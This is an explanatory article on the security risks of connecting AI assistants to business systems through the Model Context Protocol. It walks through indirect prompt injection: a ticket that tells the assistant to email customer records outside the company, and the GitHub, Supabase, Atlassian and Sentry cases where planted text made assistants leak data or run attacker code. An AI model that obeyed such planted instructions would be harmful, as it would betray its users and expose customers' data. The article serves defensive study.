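# Security risks of connecting AI models to company systems through the Model Context Protocol

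## What is the Model Context Protocol, and how does a company connect its systems through it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. It lets an assistant built on a language model look up a customer in a database, read a ticket from a support queue or send an email without a custom connector for each pair of assistant and system. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released the protocol in November 2024. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since built it into their own products.

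When a company connects two systems, a programmer normally decides in advance which requests one will send to the other. With MCP, a language model chooses the requests while it works, based on whatever text it has just read. Most of the security questions about the protocol come from this difference.

### A conventional integration

A retailer might want every support ticket to show the customer's latest orders. The ticket system and the order system each have an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that other programs may send. Each kind of request has its own address, called an endpoint. One endpoint returns a ticket, another returns a customer's orders, and a third adds a note to a ticket. A developer writes a program that runs whenever a ticket arrives. It gets the ticket from the first endpoint, uses the customer number in it to request the orders from the second,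 and adds them to the ticket through the third.

To authorize the program, an administrator creates a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person, and gives the account permission to read tickets, read orders and add notes. The program logs in with a credential, typically a long secret string that the company keeps in a protected store.

The whole integration consists of some code, an account, a list of endpoints and a secret. A reviewer can read the code and list every call the program can make and the conditions for each. Whatever a customer types into the ticket, the program makes the same calls in the same order. Bugs can create exceptions, for instance when careless code lets a customer's text become part of a database query, but a reviewer can find the bug in the code and a developer can fix it.

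In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), Anthropic said it created the standard because each new data source needed a custom implementation. Connecting five assistants to twenty business systems could take a hundred custom connectors, but only twenty-five implementations if they all use the same protocol.

### Hosts, clients, servers and tools

The project's own overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), names the parts. The host is the AI application that people use, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and decides which calls actually go out. For each server it connects to, the host creates one client, a component that speaks the protocol to that server and to no other. The server is a program that offers the functions of some system behind it, and it usually holds or receives the credential for that system. (The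 word can mislead: an MCP server may well run on the user's own laptop.)

A tool is one function that a server offers to the model. This is a definition of a tool that returns a support ticket:

```json
{
  "name": "read_ticket",
  "description": "Return the full text of a support ticket. Use this before answering a customer.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticket_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Ticket number" }
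    },
    "required": ["ticket_id"]
  }
}
```

The schema at the bottom specifies the tool's arguments for the client and the model. The description is ordinary English, and the model uses it to determine whether the tool fits the job. A conventional API's manual might contain a similar sentence, but only the developer reads it, and the manual's wording doesn't affect how the finished program runs.

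Servers can also offer resources, such as the contents of a file, and prompts, which are reusable templates for instructing a model. Unlike resources and prompts, tools can change something in another system.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee of the retailer types "What is ticket 4821 about?" into an assistant that has a connection to the ticket server.

Before the model can choose a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back the tool definitions. The MCP specification lets a server tailor this list to the caller's permissions and change it over time. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and places the definitions in the model's context. The context is all the text the model reads at once: the host's instructions, the conversation, the tool definitions and the results of earlier calls. Hosts with many servers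 can keep the context shorter by loading definitions only as the model needs them.

The model then produces output. This could be an answer to the employee, but here it is a request to use `read_ticket` with the number 4821. The model cannot open a network connection itself. It writes the name of the tool and the arguments in a fixed format, and the host picks them up. At this point the host can run a check of its own, or show the call to the employee and wait for approval. If the call may go ahead, the client sends this message:

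```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_ticket",
    "arguments": { "ticket_id": "4821" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "support-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
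}
```

The message follows JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for calling functions in another program. The fields under `_meta` give the protocol version, the name of the client software and the optional features the client supports. The protocol does not verify that name, and its official schema warns servers against relying on it for security decisions.

Next, the server validates the arguments and makes an ordinary API request, called the downstream call, to the ticket system. This call can use the same endpoint and the same kind of credential as the conventional program would have, and it need not include any indication that a model chose it.

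The ticket system returns the ticket, the server puts the text in a result, and the host adds that result to the context. The model reads the ticket and either answers the employee or writes another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no more tool calls. If ticket 4821 does not exist, the server's error message normally goes back to the model as text, so the model can correct the argument and try again. A conventional program would stop or follow a branch that a developer had written for the case.

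The specification describes tools as "model-controlled". It also states that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, a capitalized SHOULD marks a recommendation that allows exceptions. The specification doesn't prescribe how to involve the user. One company's assistant may therefore ask before every call while another's never asks, without either violating the standard.

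Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history, and the ticket server in the example receives little more than a ticket number. The model, however, receives the results from every server it uses in a single context.

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is possible because a language model takes in the employee's question, the tool descriptions and the body of a ticket as one long sequence. The host can mark where each part begins and ends, but the model has to learn in training to treat the parts differently, and no separate mechanism inside it enforces the boundaries. Someone with no authority over the assistant can therefore influence what it does by writing a sentence in a document it reads.

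### Local and remote servers, tokens and scopes

A local server runs on the same machine as the host. The host starts the server as a process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, a channel the specification calls stdio. It typically serves a single client. Claude Desktop, for example, can start a file server that reads and writes documents on the user's disk. Unless someone confines it, a local server normally has the same rights as the user who launched it.

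A remote server runs elsewhere, communicates over HTTP and typically serves many clients. Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, runs its official MCP server on its own platform. A company can also run remote servers inside its own network.

A remote server that gives access to private data has to establish who is calling it. It usually does this with an access token, a credential that the client attaches to each request and that generally expires after a limited time. Most are bearer tokens, which means anyone who holds one can use it. A token usually carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading tickets or sending mail. If a token has only the scope for reading tickets, the service should refuse an attempt to reply to one. Such a scope covers a type of action, but doesn't record which ticket the employee was asking about or why.

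The project recommends obtaining tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or an organisation grant an application limited access without handing over a password. The token that gives access to the MCP server may be separate from the credential that the server uses for the downstream call, with a different owner and different permissions.

In a large company, employees need not arrange any of this themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes how an administrator can authorise a connector once, through the identity provider that already manages staff logins. Employees then get the connection when they first log in, according to the groups they belong to. Another feature, then a research preview, links Claude to servers inside a private network without exposing them to the internet. Such features remove most of the work of connecting another system, and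 an employee's assistant may be able to reach several systems that the employee did not connect.

### History and adoption

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic. According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), it was originally designed for one AI application to communicate with a server process on the same computer. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month. In December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, which reported 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

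The protocol's original design worked poorly for large deployments. A client and a server began with a handshake, and the server could then issue a session identifier that every later request had to include. A busy service runs many copies of its server, so sessions either tied each client to one copy or required all the copies to share a session store. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now includes everything the server needs to process it, so any copy can respond.

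Some tasks still need memory from one call to the next, such as filling a shopping basket. The server now returns an identifier for the basket, and the model passes it back as an argument in later calls. This state, which the transport layer used to track, is now in the model's context. The same revision tightened the rules on authorization and put the tool's name in the HTTP headers, where a gateway (an intermediary that a company can route its MCP traffic through) can read it without opening the message.

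Most adoption figures come from parties with an interest in the protocol. The most common figure is the number of downloads of the software kits developers use to build clients and servers. MCP Protocol Blog, an unofficial copy of the project's blog, reported 97 million downloads a month in December 2025. Anthropic put the number above 400 million in July 2026. *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, published by Diario TI, cites an Anthropic figure of over 700 million by late November and notes that nobody has verified it independently. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The Diario TI article also reports more than 10,000 connectors for Claude, while Anthropic's directory listed just over 950 servers in July, though the two numbers probably count different things.

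Tool calls are a better guide to use. Claude handled more than 1.2 billion of them a month through MCP-compatible connectors in the first quarter of 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a report on a talk by Soria Parra. The only figure for ChatGPT is a growth rate. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August as in January.

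Since November 2026, servers have been able to give Claude "skills" as well as tools, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). Skills are written instructions for doing particular jobs with the service, and Claude loads them when it needs them.

### A support assistant with six tools

The retailer from the earlier examples gives its support staff an assistant. The host is a chat window on the employee's screen. It connects to three remote servers, each of which holds a credential for the system it provides access to.

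| Server | Tool | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket server | `read_ticket` | Reads a support ticket |
| Ticket server | `reply_to_ticket` | Sends a reply to the customer who opened the ticket |
| Customer server | `get_customer` | Reads a customer's record |
| Customer server | `list_orders` | Reads a customer's order history |
| Office server | `search_documents` | Reads the company's internal documents |
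| Office server | `send_email` | Sends an email to any address |

Four of the tools read and two send. The email tool accepts any recipient because support staff also write to couriers and suppliers.

An employee types "Please deal with ticket 4821". The model calls `read_ticket` and finds a customer asking why a kettle has not arrived. It looks up the customer and the order, which left the warehouse nine days ago, and searches the internal documents for the policy on late parcels, which allows a replacement after seven days. The model then writes to the courier with `send_email` and uses `reply_to_ticket` to tell the customer that a new kettle is on its way. No developer specified this sequence of six calls, and a ticket about a forgotten password would have led to a different one.

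The texts that the model reads have different authors. Employees write the internal documents, and the shop's own software generates the order history. The customer record combines staff notes with a name and address that the customer typed in. The tickets come from customers, and anyone can create one through the contact form on the retailer's website.

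## What changes when a model, rather than a program, decides which calls to make?

The retailer could run its support assistant on the same accounts as a conventional program, with the same permissions. If no account may delete an order, neither the program nor the assistant can delete one. But the program can also make only the calls in its code, in the sequences the code allows. The assistant can make any sequence of calls to its tools, provided the arguments are valid, and its choice depends on text that outsiders may partly have written.

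### The limits as sets

Suppose the conventional program answers questions about late parcels. It reads a ticket with `read_ticket`, looks up that customer's orders with `list_orders` and sends the delivery date with `reply_to_ticket`. The assistant has these three tools and the other three from the earlier table. Three sets of call sequences describe what each can do:

- *P* contains every sequence that the accounts' permissions allow.
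- *T* contains every sequence that someone could build from the assistant's six tools with valid arguments.
- *C* contains every sequence that the program's code can produce.

Since the program uses only tools that the assistant also has, everything in *C* is in *T* as well:

*C* ∩ *P* ⊆ *T* ∩ *P* ⊆ *P*

Here ∩ means "in both sets" and ⊆ means "is contained in". The program can carry out anything in *C* ∩ *P*, and the assistant anything in *T* ∩ *P*. The choice of tools restricts the assistant a little. The office account might have permission to delete email, but the model can't use that permission without a tool for deleting email.

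For a given ticket, *C* contains one sequence, while *T* contains many more. The kettle request took six calls, and with six tools to choose from at each call, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 possible sequences, even ignoring the arguments. Nearly all of these are useless, and a well-trained model will almost never produce them. They are possible only in the sense that nothing outside the model prevents them, unless the host adds its own check.

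If an attacker finds a bug that lets them run their own code inside the program, the program's limit fails and they can reach everything in *P*. The assistant can leave *C* without a bug, because the retailer bought it to choose new sequences.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes control flow (the order in which a system carries out its steps) "determined by semantic context rather than code". *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of 222 open-source server projects, notes that the arguments are also determined while the system runs. The arguments matter as much as the order. The late-parcel program always passes `list_orders` the customer number from the ticket, while a model can pass any number that fits the schema. Calling the same three tools in the same order can therefore give a customer details of his own kettle order or of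 a stranger's purchases.

None of this follows from the message format. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification lets implementers offer tools through any interface they like. A developer can write ordinary code that calls MCP tools in a fixed order, or have a model sort tickets into categories while code makes the calls. Either design restores *C*. A model that chooses among conventional API calls creates the same problem without MCP.

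The missing limit also makes excess permissions riskier. Administrators often give a service account more permissions than its program needs, which does little harm unless someone steals the credential or alters the code. A model, however, can use the extra permissions on any request if a tool exposes them. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025), Jason Keirstead, a security strategist at the company Simbian, says that a service account for a bot that does the same thing every day is very different from one for an AI agent.

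### Counting the flows

A flow is a pair of tools, one that reads information from one system and one that can send it out through another. Counting flows is more manageable than counting call sequences, which are too numerous to be a useful measure.

The assistant has four reading tools and two sending tools, so it has 4 × 2 = 8 flows. The late-parcel program contains one, from `list_orders` to `reply_to_ticket`. Support staff use some of the other seven every week, for example to quote a returns policy to a customer. The rest include flows that nobody would want, such as emailing internal documents to an address outside the company.

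With *r* reading tools and *s* sending tools, there are *r* × *s* flows. An assistant for a whole department might have 25 reading tools and 15 sending tools, which gives 375 flows. It would have a little under seven times as many tools as the support assistant (40 compared with 6), but almost 47 times as many flows. Another sending tool would add four flows to the support assistant and 25 to the department's.

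The count leaves out combinations of reading tools. A model can read from several systems before it sends anything, and counting each combination separately gives the support assistant 30 flows and the department's assistant about 503 million. The count also ignores arguments, although `send_email` accepts any email address, and it treats all flows as equally likely, which they aren't. It works best as a rough measure of how much a company would have to rule out before it could say what its assistant cannot do.

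### Hardy's confused deputy

Security engineers called part of this problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers to many customers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the engineers gave it special permission to write any file in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

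A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. For example, a user might trick a compiler into changing a file that only the compiler has permission to change.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse any output file in another directory, but users had good reasons to put output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would hold more later. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the engineers, with no way to tell the operating system which one it was using for a particular write. The engineers added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules grew more complicated.

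His preferred remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The engineers would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. The user would give it a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name, so a user with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there.

The support assistant resembles the compiler. The customer server accepts `get_customer` because its credential permits the lookup. The call looks the same whether the employee's question or a sentence in a ticket led to it, and no field in the message records the difference. (Writers on MCP also use "confused deputy" for an attack on OAuth consent, where the trick works on a login instead of a model.)

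Capabilities would remove most of *T* if the retailer gave the assistant access only to ticket 4821, the customer who opened it and that customer's orders. But a model differs from Hardy's compiler, in which one part of the code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output. The code fixed the purpose of each write, and the compiler only lacked a way to specify it. A model has no reliable record of which sentence in its context led to a call, so an outsider's text can still get it to misuse two capabilities together, even if there were good reasons to grant both.

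*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity. Integrity here means that untrusted input does not influence an action that should depend only on trusted input. A support assistant can't answer a ticket unless the ticket's untrusted text influences what it does.

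### Three conditions for data theft

Some combinations of tools are much riskier than others. Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term prompt injection, describes one in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data when an assistant has access to private data, reads content that the attacker can influence, and can send information out.

The retailer's three servers meet these conditions unevenly:

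| Server | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket server | Other customers' tickets | Tickets | Replies to the customer who opened a ticket |
| Customer server | Customer records and orders | Names and addresses that customers typed | None |
| Office server | Internal documents | None | Email to any address |

Someone could reasonably approve the customer server by itself because it sends nothing. The office server can send, but it reads only what employees wrote. The ticket server meets all three conditions alone, but it exposes only tickets. Once the host connects all three servers, a ticket from a stranger can lead the model to look up customer records, search internal documents and email what it finds to any address, without any change to the servers' permissions or code.

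A malicious server can steal data from another server without contacting it, because both are connected to the same model. In *Trivial Trojans* (2025), for example, a weather server cannot query a banking server but can instruct the assistant to do it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that each operation in such a theft looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals the theft.

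Willison blames MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public servers to measure how the capabilities needed for data theft are spread across them. They used a language model to classify what each tool could do, then ran the suspicious ones and checked the results by hand. They confirmed that 487 tools could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only 19 could do more than one of these, and two could do all three. Inspecting tools one at a time would find very few that could steal data alone.

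The census covers servers that people can install and start with a single command, so it provides little evidence about the remote servers that companies often use. The researchers also couldn't register for the outside services that about 30% of the servers needed.

They then arranged popular tools in ten chains of three, nine of which combined tools from different servers, and planted instructions in content that the first tool would fetch. The host was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, which the researchers had set to run calls without asking. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, and the counts for each chain add up to 36 successful attacks in 100 trials. The chain that never leaked joined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. The researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model to use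 them together, which is one reason not to rely on a count of flows alone.

In a further test on one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most. The three conditions therefore make theft possible, but how often an attacker succeeds depends on the model and on what the host allows.

Stolen data can leave by less obvious routes than an email tool. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, and even an image that the host loads or a link that the user clicks, because the address can contain the data. This makes the third condition easy to meet by accident.

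Data theft needs all three conditions, but other kinds of damage can require only outside text and a tool that changes something. If the retailer added a tool for issuing refunds, a misleading ticket could cost it money without any private data leaving the company.

### Doesn't ordinary software suffer from injection too?

A web developer could fairly ask why this kind of security risk deserves separate treatment. The bug mentioned earlier, in which a customer's text becomes part of a database query, is called SQL injection, after the language of such queries. It is nearly thirty years old and can cause a company to lose its whole database.

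Developers have a dependable remedy, the prepared statement:

```sql
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE customer_name = ?
```

The program sends the database this command with a question mark in place of the customer's text. The database works out the structure of the command first and receives the text separately, as a value, so the text can't change that structure. If the customer types a command, the database treats it as a name to search for.

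A language model has no equivalent of the question mark that holds a place for data in a SQL query. In the 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The markers that the host puts around untrusted text make the right prediction more likely but don't guarantee it.

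How well a model separates the two is something researchers can measure. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, define a separation score. Take a model *g* that receives an instruction *s* and some data *d*, and a short extra request *x*, called the probe. Put the probe in the data, then put it in the instruction, and compare the outputs:

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

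D measures how different the two distributions of outputs are, and E averages over many examples. The score is zero for a model that joins instruction and data into one text, because it behaves identically both times. It should be high for a model that never follows instructions in the data, because that model carries out the probe when it appears in the instruction and only processes it when it appears in the data.

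To estimate how well a model separates instructions from data, the researchers use probes, which are requests whose answers are easy to detect. For example, the instruction might be to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, while the text ends by asking for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text to judge. The score is based on the cases where the expected word appears when the probe is in the instruction. It is the share of those cases in which the word is absent when the probe is in the data. On 9,160 examples, no model they tested in 2024 achieved high separation. Careful prompting and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

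One example has no attacker. A model acting as an email client was told to summarise some emails and never to obey requests inside them. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model called the function for sending email.

Researchers have also tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) changes how the model represents each token internally, depending on which of the two the token belongs to. That gives the model a clearer signal than a label in the text, but the model still has to learn from examples how to use that signal.

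Unlike a SQL database, a support assistant has to follow some of the instructions it finds in its data to be useful. In the kettle example, the model found the rule about late parcels in an internal document and followed it, as the employee wanted. If the customer had asked for the new kettle to go to her sister's address, that would also have been a request inside data, and perhaps a reasonable one. Marking which text is instructions and which is data is therefore not enough, because the assistant still has to judge who wrote a request and what that person is entitled to ask for.

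David C thinks prompt injection may never have a remedy as complete as prepared statements are for SQL injection. By his account, even SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and became rare only once developers had better defaults.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a note from August 2026 on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 injection scenarios on coding assistants, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in a mode that spares users from approving each step. Willison would like independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such mode could catch a malicious software package installed as an ordinary setup step. The result is encouraging evidence that these assistants are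 unlikely to follow planted text, but it doesn't establish which calls they cannot make, whereas a conventional program's code does.

Injection is an old problem, and MCP didn't create this version of it. The weakness is present whenever a model with tools can read untrusted text, as Willison (2025) says in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*. But the remedy for database injection relies on a boundary that the database enforces, and nobody has built a similar one for a model.

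### Permission and intent

A defender of the assistant might also argue that it adds no new access, because it can do only what its user is permitted to do. Under that limit, an assistant can read customer records and send email only if the employee using it may already do both.

Whether an assistant has the same rights as its user depends on whose credential each server holds, but suppose it does. The employee is allowed to look up any customer, because any customer might write in, and to email any address. The retailer gives her these broad permissions because it expects her to use them sensibly. She has been trained, she has a manager, and she could lose her job if she misuses them. When she looks up a record herself, she both holds the permission and decides to use it.

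When she types "Please deal with ticket 4821", the call sequences that would serve her request form a set *I*, which is a tiny subset of *P*, the sequences she is permitted to make. Access control checks whether a call is in *P*, and no credential specifies *I*. An attacker who writes a ticket looks for a sequence that is in *P* but outside *I*, and every permission check will let it through. Tymshare's operating system made the same kind of check when it let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

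The objection is right that an assistant with its user's permissions can do less damage than one with an administrator's, and the difference matters. But an assistant with a support employee's permissions can still send a stranger every customer record that employee can open.

David C repeats a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, after reading ticket 4821, the assistant could still look up the orders of the customer who wrote it and reply to her. It could no longer search the internal documents for the policy on late parcels or email the courier, so the employee would have to do both herself.

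## How can text in business data make a model misuse its tools?

Anyone who can put text where an AI assistant will read it can try to steer the assistant, which acts with the permissions of the employee using it. The attacker needs neither a password nor a malicious server. Every server involved can be legitimate and correctly authenticated, and return exactly the data it holds. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection because the attacker places instructions in content that a tool will fetch, rather than sending them to the model directly.

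Attackers can leave instructions for a model in many kinds of text besides tickets and emails. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) includes two examples from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Users can put an injection in the title of a pull request (a proposed change to a project) or in the biography on their profile. The study covers 95 MCP tools with confirmed weaknesses of this kind. It counts a tool as vulnerable if a dangerous flow of data exists, whether or not any particular model then obeys the instructions, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks. In a case called DockerDash, which Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes, the instructions were in the metadata of a Docker image, a packaged program. Docker's own AI assistant inspected the image and ran the attacker's commands.

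### From the contact form to an outside inbox

A customer of the retailer wants other customers' names and addresses. His invoice shows his customer number, and he guesses that the numbers run in sequence. He opens ticket 4907 through the contact form and complains about a late refund. Below the complaint, he adds instructions, written like an internal procedure, to retrieve the next ten customer records and send a copy to an email address he controls.

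An employee types "Please deal with ticket 4907". Suppose the model mistakes the paragraph in the ticket for company policy. Many models would not, but the man who opened the ticket can try again as often as he likes by opening more. In thirteen tool calls, the model reads the ticket, looks up ten customers, sends one email and replies to the man with an apology. It then tells the employee that it has answered the complaint.

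Several systems check something along the way:

| Step | Who checks what | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| The man submits the form | The website checks for spam and infected attachments | He sends a single message in plain text |
| The employee opens the assistant | The identity provider checks her login | She is who she claims to be |
| The model requests `read_ticket` | The host checks that the company has approved the tool, and the ticket server checks the token and its scope | Support staff may read every ticket |
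| The ticket enters the context | The host labels it as a tool result, but nothing checks what it asks for | The label does not bind the model |
| The model requests `get_customer` ten times | The customer server checks the format of each number and its own permission to read records | The numbers are valid, and support staff may open any customer's record |
| The model requests `send_email` | The office server checks the format of the address and the permission to send | Support staff may write to any address |
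| The model requests `reply_to_ticket` | The ticket server checks that the reply goes to the customer who opened the ticket | It does |

Each of these checks works as intended, but it examines only one call at a time, and each call is routine for support staff. The customer server never receives the ticket, so it can't compare the ten lookups with the complaint. Only the host could make that comparison, and it doesn't unless someone has added a check for it.

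If the host asks for approval before each call, the employee can stop the theft by refusing the lookups or the email. But she would have to read the arguments every time, and an unfamiliar address isn't unusual when her job involves writing to couriers.

The retailer could restrict `send_email` to a list of couriers and suppliers, but the man would then ask for the records in the reply to his ticket. Although `reply_to_ticket` can write only to the customer who opened the ticket, that customer is the attacker.

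Even a tool that posts only to colleagues can leak data to outsiders. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic's Slack MCP Server Vulnerable to Data Exfiltration* describes such a leak in Slack, a workplace chat service. Slack loads links in messages to show previews, and Anthropic's server did not turn this off. An attacker can get the assistant to post a link whose address contains the stolen data. Slack's request for the preview then sends the data to the attacker's website, even if the attacker has no access to the channel.

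### GitHub, May 2025

Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, demonstrated an attack through GitHub's official MCP server in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). GitHub stores each project in a repository, which can be public or private, and anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public one. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They planted instructions in an issue on the Pacman repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues.

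The model read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the Pacman game, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and his salary.

The server used the user's own GitHub account, which had permission to read its private repositories and publish in its public one, so GitHub accepted both calls. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

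The researchers found no bug in the server's code and conclude that GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching the server. They recommend giving the assistant access only to the repositories it needs and having the host limit each session to one repository. The one-repository limit would have blocked this attack at the first call to a private repository, but it would also prevent developers from using the assistant on two repositories at once. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules. It reports no change by GitHub.

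### Supabase, mid-2025

The security company General Analysis described a developer who asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets through the MCP server of Supabase, a database provider. One ticket contains instructions that an attacker wrote for the assistant. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) reports that the assistant follows them, reading a table of access tokens and copying it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it.

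In this case one server met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, which may be common among the servers companies use. Help Net Security reports that, according to Noma Security, half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted text and can access sensitive data.

The credential was an account called `service_role`. Supabase databases can apply row-level security, rules that set which rows each account may read, but these rules don't restrict `service_role`. General Analysis says the account bypasses the protections, while Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that MCP does not bypass them and that the server may run with higher privileges. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the database applied its rules correctly and those rules let this account read everything.

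Supabase's engineers tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any commands the results contained. They tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and also tried using a second model to detect dangerous content. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Supabase also offers a read-only mode and settings that limit the server to one project or switch off groups of tools. Read-only mode would have prevented the assistant from copying the tokens into the ticket. The company still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode, since the model can read private data and the host may give it another way to send that data out.

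Supabase's main advice is never to connect an AI agent to production data, the live data of a real business. Developers testing an application can use a copy with invented customers instead, but the retailer's assistant has to answer real customers, so the retailer can't follow this advice.

### Atlassian, June 2025

The case closest to the retailer's involves Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for handling requests from people outside a company. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) submitted a malicious support ticket as an outsider. When a support engineer processed it with Claude Sonnet through Atlassian's MCP server, the model followed the ticket's instructions using the engineer's permissions. It collected internal data that the outsider had no right to see and wrote the data into the outsider's ticket.

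The attacker never connected to the MCP server, and the engineer carried out the attack without knowing it. Waizel and colleagues at the network security company Cato Networks demonstrate this in a video but don't report how many times they tried it. The video therefore shows that the attack is possible but provides little evidence of how reliably it works. They also found many companies' public service portals through a web search. Any of these portals could receive such a ticket, but the search can't show which companies use an AI model to read their tickets.

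In a note to customers, Atlassian describes the use of MCP clients as the customer's choice. It recommends giving the AI as little access as possible, requiring a person to approve any change and logging everything the AI does. Atlassian also warns of prompt injection in general but announces no fix in the note. Six weeks after Cato's report, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published a similar attack on Cursor through a Jira MCP server, according to Snyk Labs (2025).

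### Sentry, June 2026

A website that uses Sentry to track errors includes a public key, called a DSN, so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The key can only be used to submit reports, and Sentry tells developers that it is safe to publish. Anyone can copy the key and submit a made-up error.

In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), researchers formatted a fake error so that Sentry's MCP server would return it looking exactly like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked a coding assistant such as Claude Code or Cursor to fix the unresolved errors, the assistant downloaded the attacker's software package and ran it on the developer's computer with the developer's privileges. The package could access cloud service keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories, and send them to the attacker's server.

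The instructions came in through MCP. Coding assistants can usually run commands on the user's machine, and once the package was there, it stole the data and sent it out by another route. A gateway watching the MCP traffic would have recorded only a developer's assistant asking for error reports and receiving them.

Tenet Security reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June 2026. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that Sentry responded with a content filter, but that a broader fix remains difficult. Such a filter can block wording that someone has anticipated, but an attacker can try other wording. Instructions to the model did not solve the problem either. Forkast quotes Tenet as saying that assistants ran the code even when detailed prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Supabase had a similar experience with its warnings a year earlier.

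### How many real victims are there?

None of these four cases has a publicly confirmed victim. Invariant Labs attacked its own repositories, Cato's attack was a proof of concept, and Supabase said in September 2025 that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through MCP.

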